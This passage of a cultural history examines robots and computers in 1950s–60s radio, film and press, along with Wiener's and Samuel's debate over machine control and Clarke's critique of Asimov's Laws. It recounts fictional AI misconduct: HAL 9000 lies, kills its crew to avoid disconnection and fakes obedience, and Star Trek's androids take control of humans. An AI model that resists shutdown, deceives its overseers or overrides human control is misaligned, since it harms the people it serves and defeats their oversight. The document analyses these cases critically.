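The best reply is that a machine can question a rule without wanting to be rid of it. A father can ask whether he has good reason to love his children, and even conclude that other children would have deserved it as much, without loving them less. Intelligence helps him get what he cares about, but does not by itself give him something else to care about. Asimov built his robots on this principle, since the First Law is part of what moves a positronic brain to act. Even Cutie, after reasoning its way out of obedience, keeps the beam steady. The humanoids are an even better example.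 Their brain knows what is happening on many worlds and is far cleverer than Sledge, but in all those years it has shown no sign of wanting to do anything except serve, obey and guard.

This answers the claim that a clever machine must break free, but it hardly addresses Lem's point about understanding. A mind that never changes its purpose is only as good as that purpose, and if its makers grew it without understanding it, they may not know what purpose they gave it until it acts. Sledge knew his machines' purpose because he chose the words himself, yet he still failed to foresee that they would keep Aurora from reading novels.

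## Orders and refusals on radio, film and television, 1950 to 1968

Williamson's humanoids reached American radio less than three years after they appeared in *Astounding*. On 15 April 1950 NBC broadcast "With Folded Hands" as the second of fifty episodes of *Dimension X*, a series of science fiction plays. According to the Internet Archive's notes on *Dimension X*, network radio was then about twenty years old and had never had a major science fiction series with broad appeal to adults. Generic Radio Workshop's *Dwellers In Silence*, the script of a July 1951 episode, opens by crediting NBC "in cooperation with" Street & Smith, the publisher of *Astounding*.

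The play lasts just under half an hour. Tangent Online describes a version that keeps the worried android salesman, the lodger who knows where the humanoids came from, the operations on people who resist, and an unhappy ending. The story suits radio because the humanoids do most of their work by talking, and listeners can follow their polite refusals and the reasons they give without pictures.

### Gort and the words that stop him

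*The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951) was also based on a story from *Astounding*. TCM's production history, *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, traces the film to Harry Bates's "Farewell to the Master" (October 1940), which Twentieth Century-Fox bought for $1,000, half of which went to Bates. In his story, a visitor from space seems to own the robot, but the robot turns out to be the master. The film-makers reversed this, so that the visitor, Klaatu, gives the orders and the eight-foot robot, Gort, carries them out.

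Within minutes of the landing in Washington, Klaatu takes out a gift for the President, and a nervous soldier mistakes it for a weapon and shoots him. Gort appears on the ramp and fires a ray from behind his visor. According to the film reference site Filmsite, he melts the rifles, tanks and guns without hurting anybody. Gort stops when the wounded Klaatu calls out, "Gort! Deglet ovrosco!"

Later Klaatu fears that the army will kill him and that Gort will retaliate. He teaches a woman named Helen Benson to say "Klaatu barada nikto" to the robot. Soldiers do kill him, and Gort advances on Helen with his visor opening. When she says the words, Gort carries her into the ship, fetches Klaatu's body and revives him for a time.

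Klaatu then tells a gathering of scientists that his people have created a race of robots to patrol the planets and keep the peace. In IMDb's text of the speech, the robots hold "absolute power over us" in matters of aggression, and "This power cannot be revoked." He warns that they will burn Earth to a cinder if it takes its violence into space.

The speech is hard to reconcile with what Gort has just done. He is supposed to act automatically at the first sign of violence, yet when a soldier shot Klaatu, Gort destroyed only weapons, and he has twice stopped because somebody spoke to him. One possible explanation is that Klaatu's people cannot cancel the robots' standing order to punish aggressors, but an envoy can tell a robot that a particular incident does not call for punishment. Police work roughly this way when a victim declines to press charges.

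In *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), Gort also obeys Helen, who is not an envoy. She does not know what Klaatu's words mean, and nobody in the film translates them. If Gort obeys anyone who says them, they are a password, and an aggressor who overheard it could switch off the robot police. If he obeys because the message is plainly from Klaatu, he is judging who sent it and why, and his reaction is much less automatic than Klaatu's speech claims. The film does not settle which explanation is right. It does make clear why Klaatu's people would want to give the robots a power they could not take back, since an aggressor who believed they could call off the robots would try to frighten or bribe them.

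The radio version gives a different idea of who controls the robots. In Generic Radio Workshop's *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, a transcript of the *Lux Radio Theatre* broadcast of 4 January 1954, Klaatu warns that "Nothing you have here on Earth can stop them", but he does not mention his own people giving up any power. Gort is simply a weapon too strong for Earth, so it is not puzzling that he obeys a spoken command. The narrator also credits him with intuition and "a dim power of reason", which makes it easier to believe that he understands Helen's message.

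The film cost $960,000 to make and, according to TCM, grossed $1.8 million worldwide on first release. If tickets averaged fifty cents, that would be 3.6 million admissions. The number would be considerably higher if the $1.8 million is only the studio's share of ticket sales, as published figures of the time often were. According to Filmsite, the film's first showing on network television was in March 1962, on NBC's *Saturday Night at the Movies*.

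### Robby's two refusals

Gort never refuses an order. The best-known refusal on screen before 1968 is in *Forbidden Planet* (1956). According to Filmsite's *Forbidden Planet*, it was the first science fiction film in colour and CinemaScope, and the first to give a robot a personality and its own screen credit.

Robby is the servant of Dr. Morbius. Morbius and his daughter, Altaira, are the survivors of an expedition to a distant planet. When a ship commanded by John Adams comes to look for the expedition, Morbius shows his guests that the robot is safe. He has Robby fire Adams's pistol at a tree, which shows that the gun works and that Robby can use it. Then he tells Robby to aim at Adams "right between the eyes and fire."

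Sci-fi Interfaces' *Robbie the Robot* (2012), an essay on the film's machines, describes the result. Robby's motors click and whir, his transparent dome glows pinkish red, and blue sparks jump across it. Morbius explains that Robby is helpless, caught in a "sub-electronic dilemma" between a direct order and his "basic inhibitions against harming rational beings," and that he would burn out every circuit in his body if it continued. When Morbius cancels the order, the sparks stop at once and the glow fades over a few seconds.

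Dirks, in *Forbidden Planet*, a guide to the film's scenes, takes this as an illustration of Asimov's Laws, but it only partly fits them. Under the Three Laws the ban on harm outranks the order, so a robot told to shoot a man should refuse and keep working normally. Robby behaves as if the order and the inhibition were equally strong. He is closer to Speedy, who was stuck at a fixed distance from the selenium pool, or to Herbie, who collapsed because either answer he could give would hurt someone. Morbius's phrase "rational beings" also covers more creatures than the First Law does, and it doesn't mention harm through inaction.

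Sci-fi Interfaces finds the design strange because it damages the robot when the person who gives the order is at fault. It compares Robby to an email server that shuts down because somebody tried to send a virus, and suggests that he should ignore the instruction and politely explain why. The design also means that anyone could disable Robby by ordering a murder. On film, though, the freeze lets the audience see that two commands conflict inside the machine, which a polite explanation could not do, and the audience will recognise the sparks when they come back.

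By the climax of *Forbidden Planet*, an invisible creature has been killing Adams's crew. The planet's vanished inhabitants, the Krell, built a machine that turns thoughts into solid matter, and Adams has worked out that it is giving a body to the hatred in Morbius's unconscious mind. Morbius refuses to believe this. As the creature tears at the steel shutters of the house, Morbius shouts to Robby to kill it. Filmsite's *Forbidden Planet* describes the robot sputtering, short-circuiting and shutting down, and quotes Adams as saying, "It's no use. He knows it's your other self."

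Without the first scene this would look like a breakdown. With it, the audience can reason as follows:

1. Robby can fire a weapon at a tree without any trouble.
2. He freezes when Morbius orders him to harm a rational being.
3. He freezes when Morbius orders him to kill the creature.
4. Killing the creature would therefore harm a rational being, and the only candidate is Morbius himself.

A safety device introduced to reassure some guests now serves as a test of what the monster is. The test isn't conclusive, because Robby might have failed for some other reason, and the film doesn't show how he knows what his master refuses to admit. But the ending supports Robby's judgment, because when Morbius finally confronts the creature and renounces it, it vanishes and he is fatally injured.

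The same scene shows that Robby's rule lacks a clause against allowing harm through inaction. By freezing, he avoids harming Morbius but leaves Morbius, Altaira and Adams to face the creature without him. An earlier scene suggests the same gap. While delivering sixty gallons of bourbon to the ship's cook, Robby turns as if he has heard something, and the cook asks whether anybody is coming. "No sir, nothing coming this way," Robby answers. Soon afterwards the creature crosses the electric fence and kills a man on the ship. Robby's answer may be literally true, since the creature was heading for the ship and not for the cook. If Robby did notice it, an inaction clause would have required him to raise the alarm.

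Between these scenes, Robby also guards the house under a standing order. When Adams and the ship's doctor arrive at night to warn the family, he announces that he is "monitored to admit no one at this hour" and neutralises their weapons with a beam, without harming them. Altaira then says, "Robby, Emergency Cancellation. Archimedes," and he lets them in. She did not give the original order and offers no reason for cancelling it, but like Helen, she knows the right words. Robby shows no sign of weighing the visitors' warning against his order, so the safety of everyone in the house depends on Altaira being awake and knowing the code.

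An hour-long radio version of *Forbidden Planet*, with Robby among the characters, was broadcast across Australia on 6 September 1959. Generic Radio Workshop's *CalTex Theatre* is the script of that broadcast.

### Television robots, 1962 to 1967

Asimov's own robots came to television in 1962, when the British company ABC Weekend TV included "Little Lost Robot" in its series *Out of This World*. Leo Lehman wrote the adaptation, and Maxine Audley played Susan Calvin in the character's first screen appearance. It is the only episode of the series that survives. The story was an unlikely choice for an hour of popular drama because its danger is invisible. A robot hides after a man tells it to lose itself. It looks exactly like the robots around it but lacks half of the First Law, and viewers have to understand what the missing clause did to see why anyone is frightened.

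In the first episode of *Lost in Space*, which began on the American network CBS in September 1965, a saboteur named Dr. Zachary Smith sneaks aboard the spaceship that is to carry the Robinson family to a new planet. He orders their robot to wreck the ship eight hours after launch. Smith fails to get off in time, so he is on board when the robot activates and starts to carry out the order.

Robby would have frozen at this point, but the *Lost in Space* robot smashes equipment that keeps the family alive, even though the man who gave the order is now among its likely victims. It is not built to put human safety ahead of an instruction, or to check whether the person giving the instruction has any right to. The contrast is sharper because the two machines look alike. Robert Kinoshita, who had worked on the design of Robby, also designed this one. As the series went on, the robot became the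 companion and protector of the youngest Robinson, Will. Its character changed, as did whom it listened to, but the scripts did not present this as the repair of a faulty rule.

The *Star Trek* episode "I, Mudd", which NBC showed in November 1967, raises the same problem as the humanoids. Harry Mudd, a swindler, has landed on a planet of androids that were built to serve but have had nobody to serve since their makers died out long ago. They give him everything he asks for but won't let him leave. To get more humans to study and look after, they capture the starship *Enterprise* and bring its crew down to the planet.

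Captain Kirk demands his ship back, and the androids refuse. Their leader, Norman, tells him that humans are too greedy and corruptible to roam the galaxy freely. The androids will therefore serve humans until they become dependent and the androids can control them. The humanoids use the same method for a different reason. They take away Underhill's car because he might hurt himself in it, whereas Norman wants to contain humans because they hurt others. In that respect he is more like Gort, although Norman plans to control people by making them comfortable, while Gort's makers use threats.

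Kirk's crew win by behaving absurdly until the androids' reasoning fails. They finish with an ancient puzzle, in which Kirk tells Norman that everything Mudd says is a lie, and Mudd then tells him, "I am lying." If Mudd's statement is true, he is lying and it is false, but if it is false, he is telling the truth. Norman cannot stop trying to resolve the contradiction, and he seizes up. Calvin broke Herbie in much the same way, but Herbie's dilemma was about whom he would hurt, while Norman's has no bearing on anyone's welfare.

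### HAL 9000

Five months later, in April 1968, Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* opened in the United States. Kubrick wrote the screenplay with the British novelist Arthur C. Clarke (not the Clarke who wrote the 1993 article on Asimov's Laws). The film's computer, HAL 9000, runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three others are in hibernation. HAL has no body apart from the ship. It watches through red lenses in every compartment, speaks in a mild, courteous voice, and controls the doors, the small repair pods and the air.

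The trouble begins when HAL asks Bowman whether he has had second thoughts about the mission. HAL mentions the secrecy of the preparations, the rumours of something dug up on the Moon, and the odd decision to put three of the crew aboard already asleep. Bowman guesses that HAL is preparing a report on the crew's psychology, and HAL agrees. A moment later, HAL announces that a part in the antenna linking the ship with Earth will fail within seventy-two hours.

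Bowman brings the part in and finds nothing wrong with it. Controllers on Earth report that an identical computer there disagrees with HAL, and HAL replies that the discrepancy can only be due to human error. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod, where HAL cannot hear them, and agree to disconnect its higher functions if the part turns out to be sound. HAL reads their lips through the window.

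When Poole goes outside to put the part back, HAL uses his pod to kill him. Bowman takes another pod to recover the body, and while he is away HAL turns off the life support of the three sleeping men. Bowman returns and orders HAL to open the pod bay doors. HAL answers, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." It adds that it knows the two men were planning to disconnect it, and that the mission is too important to let Bowman jeopardise it.

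Asimov's robots disobey to keep people from harm, and so do the humanoids, as they see it. HAL's refusal to let Bowman back into the ship would kill him, since he has left his helmet behind. HAL places a standing order to complete the mission above Bowman's order and his life. Robby's sparks made a conflict visible, but HAL is as polite as it was over a game of chess, and the audience cannot tell from its manner whether it is conflicted. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and disconnects HAL piece by piece as it tells him that it is afraid.

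#### Clarke's explanation

In the novel, also called *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Clarke explains why HAL malfunctions. HAL's makers designed it to process information without distorting or concealing it. The mission's planners then told HAL the real purpose of the voyage, to investigate a signal sent by an object buried on the Moon, and ordered it to keep this from Bowman and Poole. Having to deceive the two men while working with them every day, HAL develops something like a neurosis and begins to make mistakes that it cannot recognise as its own. Because Earth monitors its performance over the radio link, HAL comes to experience the link as a conscience, and its false report concerns the equipment that maintains the link.

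The conflict over secrecy is often given as the reason for HAL's killings, but in the novel it directly explains only HAL's errors. Those errors lead the men to threaten to disconnect HAL, and it turns to murder to prevent that. HAL has never slept, so it does not know that one can wake again, and it takes disconnection to be death. It also has instructions to continue the mission alone if the crew are out of action.

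The first stage resembles Asimov's "Runaround", where two instructions of similar strength leave the robot Speedy talking nonsense. The second stage could not occur in a Three Laws robot. Speedy still abandons his own safety when a man is dying, even though his makers strengthened his Third Law. No rule overrides HAL's wish to survive. A First Law would not have cured HAL's neurosis, and its reports might still have been wrong, but it would have had to let Bowman switch it off.

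The refusal is different in the book, which has no exchange about the pod bay doors. Bowman, inside the ship, demands manual control of the hibernation system so that he can wake the others, and threatens to disconnect HAL unless it obeys every order from then on. HAL hands over that control, then opens the airlocks and lets the air out of the ship. Pretending to obey in this way is arguably worse than refusing openly.

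#### What viewers knew in 1968

The novel came out in the summer, some months after the film opened, so the first audiences could not have read Clarke's explanation. Later audiences had it only if they read the book. Clarke returned to the subject in a 1982 sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*.

The film does provide a basis for his account. In a television interview early in the voyage, HAL says that no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake or distorted information. After Bowman disconnects HAL, a recorded briefing plays in which an official reveals that only HAL has known the purpose of the mission during the voyage. An attentive viewer in April 1968 could have concluded from these two scenes that somebody had ordered an honest machine to keep a secret, although no character in the film does.

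Other explanations fit the film about as well. HAL may have made an ordinary mistake and killed to protect its perfect record. It may have been afraid of dying, as it says at the end. Or it may have heard doubt in Bowman's reply about the mission and invented the fault to cut the ship off from Earth. HAL's own explanation, that the men were endangering the mission by planning to disconnect it, is the weakest because it doesn't account for the false report, which came before that plan. Kubrick and Clarke developed the film and the novel together but let them diverge, even over the ship's destination, which is Saturn in the novel. Clarke's diagnosis is therefore good evidence about HAL in the novel, but only a plausible reading of HAL in the film.

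### What the screen kept from the page

Robby, Norman and HAL refuse orders on screen, as the humanoids do on radio, but Gort stops when he is told to, and the *Lost in Space* robot carries out a murderous order. In each case, a phrase, a glow or a closed door shows the audience within seconds whether a human being can control the machine.

"Little Lost Robot" is about the wording of a rule. *Forbidden Planet* is partly about this too, because Morbius states Robby's rule in a sentence and the climax depends on the audience remembering it. Norman's argument is about human nature, and Klaatu announces what the robots will do without considering how they might misjudge a case.

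The printed stories devote most of their length to investigation. Powell asks for the exact words of an order, and Calvin designs one test after another for sixty-three robots. Nobody investigates this way in the films or the two American television series. The closest example is Bowman's examination of the antenna part, which shows him that HAL was wrong but not why. The screen stories neglect the inaction clause most. It drives the plots of "Runaround" and "Little Lost Robot", but when Robby shuts down with the creature at the shutters, neither Adams nor Morbius remarks that he has stopped protecting them.

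## What the press and scientists said about obedient machines at the time

The electrical company Westinghouse built a metal man called Elektro for the 1939 World's Fair in New York, where people could watch it take orders more than a year before Asimov's first robot story was published. Elektro greeted millions of visitors there, according to GBH's *America's First Celebrity Robot Is Staging a Comeback* (2012).

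### A robot that counted syllables

Elektro stood seven feet tall and had 26 tricks, including saluting, counting on its fingers and smoking a cigarette. Its novelty was that a handler could make it walk by speaking into a microphone. Marsh's *Elektro the Moto-Man Had the Biggest Brain at the 1939 World's Fair* quotes the speech in which it claimed to have "a very fine brain of 48 electrical relays." The speech was played from a record, according to the Computer History Museum's *Elektro and Sparko at the World's Fair*. Most of the brain stood behind a curtain, according to a book quoted in Geek Frontiers' *The Robots of Westinghouse*, and a cable carried its signals into the robot's right foot.

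Elektro could not recognise words. Its equipment turned the sound of a command into electrical pulses, and its relays responded to their number and spacing. Time's *Science*, a news item from before the fair, had already reported that the robot responded only to the syllables, not the words. Later accounts disagree about the code. *HM Elektro* quotes a 1978 book by Jasia Reichardt, which says that two words started an action, one word stopped it and four words reset the relays. Today I Found Out's *The World's First Celebrity Robot* gives the sample command "Will you come / down / front please?", with groups of three, one and two syllables. If that is right, Elektro would presumably also have come forward on hearing "Do not come / down / front please", which has the same syllable pattern.

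At a rehearsal for reporters in Pittsburgh, the designer, J. M. Barnett, told Elektro to raise an arm, and it began to walk backwards. He ordered it to stop, but his phrasing got worse as he grew excited, and it kept going until he cut off the power. Time called this nice publicity and joked that the robot had disobeyed its master. Urgency strengthens an order in Asimov's stories, but here it spoiled the rhythm of Barnett's command, so Elektro didn't register it. Barnett was safe because he could see what was wrong and reach the switch. Twenty years later, scientists were arguing about whether the people in charge of faster machines would be able to do the same.

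### "Brains" and "robots" in the headlines

The next machine to become famous was ENIAC, an electronic computer with no arms or legs. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built it for the US Army, which showed it to the press in February 1946. It weighed thirty tons and contained over 17,000 vacuum tubes. Martin (1995) studied how journalists described it in *ENIAC*, which adapts part of her 1993 article.

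Martin used 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947. They came from an archive of documents from *Sperry Rand v. Honeywell*, a lawsuit between two computer companies. The archive included the personal papers of John Mauchly, ENIAC's co-inventor. She analysed mainly the headlines, reasoning that many readers see little else. She looked at the nouns for what the machine was compared to, the adjectives for its qualities and the verbs for what it supposedly did. The recurring nouns were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer, and the recurring qualities were fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious.

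| Description of ENIAC | A headline that Martin gives as an example |
|---|---|
| A brain | "Magic Brain Spurs Science and Technology" (*New York World-Telegram*) |
| A robot | "Robot to Yield Weather Data" (*Philadelphia Inquirer*) |
| Fast and intelligent | "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein" (*Philadelphia Evening Bulletin*) |
| Like a person | "It Thinks With Electrons" (*Popular Mechanics*) |
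| A calculator or computer | "5000 Problems A Second Easy for Calculator" (*Washington Post*) |

Martin concludes that the press consistently preferred exciting metaphors, kept using them into the early 1960s, and so raised hopes that later turned into disappointment and distrust. Her evidence shows that such language was common but not how common, because she gives examples of each kind without counting them, and the kinds overlap. One of her "brain" headlines calls the machine the "Brain Child" of a Hopkins man, which may only mean that he thought of it. She also assumes that clippings preserved in one archive are representative.

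Her larger claim, that the headlines shaped public attitudes for decades, rests on later surveys in which many people still described computers as awesome thinking machines. But the headlines of 1946 were only one of many places people could have picked up that idea. *Imagining the thinking machine*, a study of magazine articles on artificial intelligence, traces a powerful cultural myth of a thinking machine through the 1950s and 1960s.

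The headlines Martin prints are about how clever and quick the machine was, and none is about what it would do if somebody gave it a harmful order. Obedience came up when the builders tried to tone down these claims. The War Department said that ENIAC did not replace creative human thinking. Mauchly told a school pupil who had written to him about algebra that a calculating machine can do only arithmetic, and that a person has to know which operations it should carry out. The British physicist Douglas Hartree complained about the phrase "electronic brain" in a letter to the London *Times*, which printed it under a headline that called the term misleading.

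By 1950 the worries had become more specific. That year, the Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* reported fears that "robots", meaning computers, might go insane, or that men like Hitler and Stalin might use them to rule the world. The second fear is closer to the stories about orders, since the danger of a dictator's computer would come from its obedience. The builders told the magazine that they did not share these fears and that the machines would create jobs. Job losses seem to have been the more common worry. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes cartoons about office workers displaced by electronic brains, and a publicity campaign, including testimony to Congress, in which the business-machine industry tried to persuade people that this would not happen.

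### Wiener and the monkey's paw

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote *Cybernetics*, was not reassured by machine builders' claim that a machine does only what people tell it to do. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. It also rejected the conclusion people drew from that belief, that they could always step in and change what the machine was doing.

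Wiener's first piece of evidence was a program that played checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing machine gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning machine also reviews the games it has played and changes the weights to fit the ones it won. Wiener wrote that after ten to twenty hours, such a machine could beat its programmer with tactics the programmer had not foreseen. He allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but they might do so long after it had finished its task.

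An owner with a switch can't stop a machine in time unless he knows when to use it. Similarly, a patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

The factory can be put into numbers, which are made up here. If it goes on making bottles that nobody will buy, then

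unsold bottles = bottles per day × days before the owner finds out

At 1,000 bottles a day, he is left with 180,000 bottles after 180 days. A factory twice as fast would leave him with 360,000, even though its program is no worse and his switch works perfectly. To keep the loss at 180,000, he would have to find out in 90 days. Wiener meant this when he said that people's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance.

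He illustrated the problem of the wrong purpose, as distinct from that of late discovery, with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". A sergeant major brings back from India a talisman that grants three wishes to each of three people. His friend wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where the friend's son works arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company, while admitting no responsibility, is sending £200. The father then wishes for his son to come back, and a ghost knocks at the door. He uses his third wish to send it away.

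The monkey's paw grants wishes literally. The father gets exactly the sum he asked for, but he never said that he also wanted his son alive, because no father would think to say it. When he makes the other two wishes, he knows that something has gone wrong and can still give orders. Even so, the second wish has the same defect as the first, and the third only undoes the second. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it."

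He thought the error could have much worse results than a stock of bottles. Nobody could use experience of real nuclear wars to train a machine to conduct one, so its programmers would have to use a war game. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice the country's survival.

Asimov's First Law would have saved the son in Jacobs's story, because a robot bound by it could not kill anyone to get the £200, even if its owner forgot to rule that out. The Law would not stop the bottle factory from bankrupting its owner, though, because bankruptcy is not an injury unless the robot defines harm as broadly as Herbie did. A ban on harm rules out some terrible ways of carrying out an order, but the order itself may still be wrong.

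### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who worked at IBM and had written its checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that "a machine is not a genie", that it has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, it puts out nothing that people have not put in. He says any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from these by the programmer's rules. To think otherwise, he says, is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

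This answers part of Wiener's article well. Wiener compared intelligent machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both clever and subservient, and he thought that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He argued that a clever Greek slave must often have controlled his less intelligent Roman master. But the Greek had wishes of his own before anyone bought him, and a checkers program has none. A program that beats its programmer at checkers can surprise him, but that doesn't show that it wants to rule him. Wiener also wrote that these machines escape their makers' fully effective control, which overstates the case, since a programmer who loses to the program can still switch it off.

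Samuel's reply is a poor answer to the monkey's paw argument, which doesn't require the machine to have a will, and the bottle factory has none. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" even describe how the trouble arises. The owner puts in "make as many bottles as possible", and the program, following its rules, derives "keep going today". The axioms of geometry in a sense contain all the theorems, but the person who wrote them down may still be astonished by one. Samuel's own program had shown this, because he gave it the method for adjusting its weights and it found weights that let it beat him.

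Samuel does establish who is responsible, but not whether anyone is safe. He was still critical two decades later, when his draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's called the later writings an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and complained that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings (Samuel, 1981). Yet he quoted with approval Wiener's view from about 1952 that the danger in machines came from no will of their own and was merely "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings." The bottle factory is an example of this. The two men were closer on the main point than either sounded, but they differed over how much damage human stupidity could do before somebody noticed.

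Wiener's argument applies only to machines that people cannot interrupt in time. Designers can often avoid building such machines, for instance by making a factory stop every Friday until the owner has looked at the sales. Samuel could fairly have raised this objection. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the subject neither a myth nor a threat, and wrote of perplexing problems that people ought to hand over to machines.

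Samuel's principle that a machine can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed raises a difficulty, because someone must be able to write the instructions. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, an article in the business magazine *Fortune*, quotes Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser of MIT on how people recognise patterns. A person often sorts things correctly on a basis that he does not know and that is too complex to spell out, but a researcher who wants a machine to do the same must spell it out. Most people can recognise harm in this way, but few could write down how they do it.

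### Who had heard of the Three Laws?

Wiener cites no robot stories in his article. Besides Jacobs, he mentions the sorcerer's apprentice, the genie in the *Arabian Nights* and the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who had predicted that machines might come to dominate people. The passage quoted from Arthur Samuel's reply mentions the genie but not robots. Wiener later used the word in his book *God & Golem, Inc.*, where he warned that the future would not be a comfortable hammock in which people lie "waited upon by our robot slaves" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2019).

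The Laws reached people who worked with computers. The contents page of the trade journal *Computers and Automation* (1955) lists a story by Gordon R. Dickson, "The Monkey Wrench", alongside an article on reliability in data processors. In December 1962 the journal published Marcia Ascher's survey of computer stories, *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*. Ascher (1962), who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College, quotes the First and Second Laws in full, including the clause about inaction. She also quotes the anthologist Groff Conklin's opinion that other writers' widespread use of the Laws had strengthened the idea of the robot as a servant that does not rebel.

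One of Ascher's themes is "literal fulfilment". In one story a programmer leaves a seemingly minor detail out of a railway's control system, and in another a city's computers obstruct the return of people who had left because of a war. She also describes a refusal in "The Pacifist", where the designer of a military computer gives it a circuit that examines every problem, so that it answers pure mathematics properly and military questions with insults. The practical lesson she draws from fiction for her readers is that a mistaken instruction is bad but a mistaken analysis of the problem is worse, especially when human beings are part of the problem. This is very close to Wiener's point.

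She did not think the general public had read the same things. She quotes a local newspaper that reassured anyone uneasy about machines taking over that "one can always pull out the plug", two years after Wiener had explained why that might not be enough. She guessed that the most widely circulated computer story was one from *The Saturday Evening Post*, in which a woman tries to return $86.16 that the tax authorities have refunded by mistake, and their computer tells her that it does not make mistakes. The Laws of Robotics do not appear in that story. Estimating how many people had come across the Laws by 1970 would require sales figures for *I, Robot* and the magazines, and some idea of how many readers shared each copy.

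The ENIAC headlines of 1946 cannot have prompted "Runaround", which is four years older, but Williamson could have seen them before he published "With Folded Hands". The dates don't show that he did, or that Wiener took anything from Williamson, even though the humanoids resemble a machine with a colourful imitation of the right purpose. Both writers may have started from the sorcerer's apprentice or the genie and arrived at similar machines without reading each other. A letter or diary in which one of them mentions the other's work before writing his own would be better evidence of influence. Ascher's article is evidence of that kind that ideas from fiction reached a computing journal. But she also observed that most of the stories extended existing uses of computers, so some of the ideas had probably passed from computing into fiction first.

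## What engineers took from the Laws and what tests of them found

The best-known link between Asimov's stories and real machinery is Joseph Engelberger, who built Unimate, the first industrial robot, in 1958. Clarke quotes another writer's report that Engelberger credited reading *I, Robot* as a teenager with starting his fascination with robots. Engelberger later asked Asimov to write the foreword to his robotics manual.

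The recollection can't be quite right, because Engelberger, born in 1925, was twenty-five when the book came out. He may well have read the stories in magazines, since he was fifteen when "Robbie" appeared and sixteen when "Runaround" did, and later remembered them by the book's title. He also had a reason to welcome the association, because he sold real robots and stood to gain if customers pictured Asimov's harmless ones. The invitation to write the foreword is better evidence that he respected Asimov, but it came after the industry existed. Even if the recollection is true in substance, it explains why Engelberger liked robots but not how he designed them.

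Clarke goes further and claims that the Laws influence the course of robotics "if only subconsciously", because so many roboticists and programmers know them. He offers no evidence, which would be hard to find because engineers can't report an influence they are unaware of.

### A fence in place of a First Law

Clarke cites a definition of a robot as a reprogrammable device that moves material through variable programmed motions. This definition doesn't require the machine to distinguish people from objects. An arm that welds car doors makes the same movements even if somebody's head is in the way, so the protection has to come from outside the machine. A fence keeps people away, an interlock switch cuts the power when somebody opens the gate, and anyone who sees trouble can press a stop button.

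Gate interlocks rank safety above orders, much as the First Law does, since opening the gate stops the arm in the middle of its task. The ranking is built into the wiring, so an interlock works without any judgment about whether Stephen Byerley is a man or a machine, or whether hurt feelings count as harm. It stops the arm whenever the gate opens, even if the wind blew it open.

A fence can keep a robot from hitting people, but it can't make the robot help them, as the First Law's inaction clause requires. If a worker collapses across the room, the arm goes on welding. Fences also work only where people can stay away from the robot and where stopping it is safe. A robot nurse has to be near its patients, and one that is holding a patient halfway out of bed shouldn't lose power because a visitor has opened the door. Engineers become interested in the Laws when they want a robot to work among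 people.

### Clarke's list of gaps

Clarke treated Asimov's stories as thought experiments about the Laws as a design, and concluded that they mostly expose its weaknesses. Some weaknesses come from the ambiguity of ordinary words. In one story, a man tells a robot to pull a bar towards itself "firmly", and the robot, which is far stronger than he is, bends the bar and ruins the controls of a spaceship. Others come from the need to accept some harm. In "Robbie", the robot snatches a little girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. A robot that refused to cause even that much harm would have let the tractor hit her.

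Clarke also found ways to use the Laws to harm the people they are meant to protect. A man could threaten to kill himself unless the robot injures somebody else, so the robot risks harm to a human whatever it does. A burglar could tell a robot guard to wait, without moving or listening, until he says its name. Asimov's robots obey such orders. Clarke points out that Asimov never seems to have settled whether a waiting robot still watches for danger, so a casual order might stop it from following the First Law.

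The burglar's trick works partly because the Laws give a robot's owner no more authority than anybody else. Clarke rather admires this equality and contrasts it with real computer systems, which organisations design for their own benefit. But it would also make robots easy to steal, because a stranger could order a robot to come home with him, and the owner would have to catch up with them to cancel the order.

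Clarke then listed further rules that the stories seem to assume. A robot must not act unless the Laws govern its actions. It must do the job its makers programmed it for, a duty missing from the Three Laws. It must obey robots placed above it, so that one robot can supervise others. It must not help to build a robot that lacks the Laws. This longer list still leaves out animals and plants, and it has no procedure for changing the rules if people's values change. He expected a serious attempt to complete it to produce "fuzzy generalities" and no specification a programmer could use.

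He suggests that a robot in a deadlock like Speedy's should notice that it is stuck, then either choose an option at random or make a small random change and reconsider. The small change would not have helped Speedy, because he drifts back whenever he leaves his circle. A random choice between fetching the selenium and going home would have ended the circling and given the men an even chance of getting the selenium.

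Clarke's method can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen, because it relies on stories Asimov wrote about robots that go wrong. A story about a robot that worked without trouble would not have sold to *Astounding*, so the stories leave those cases out.

### "Do not harm" as a line of code

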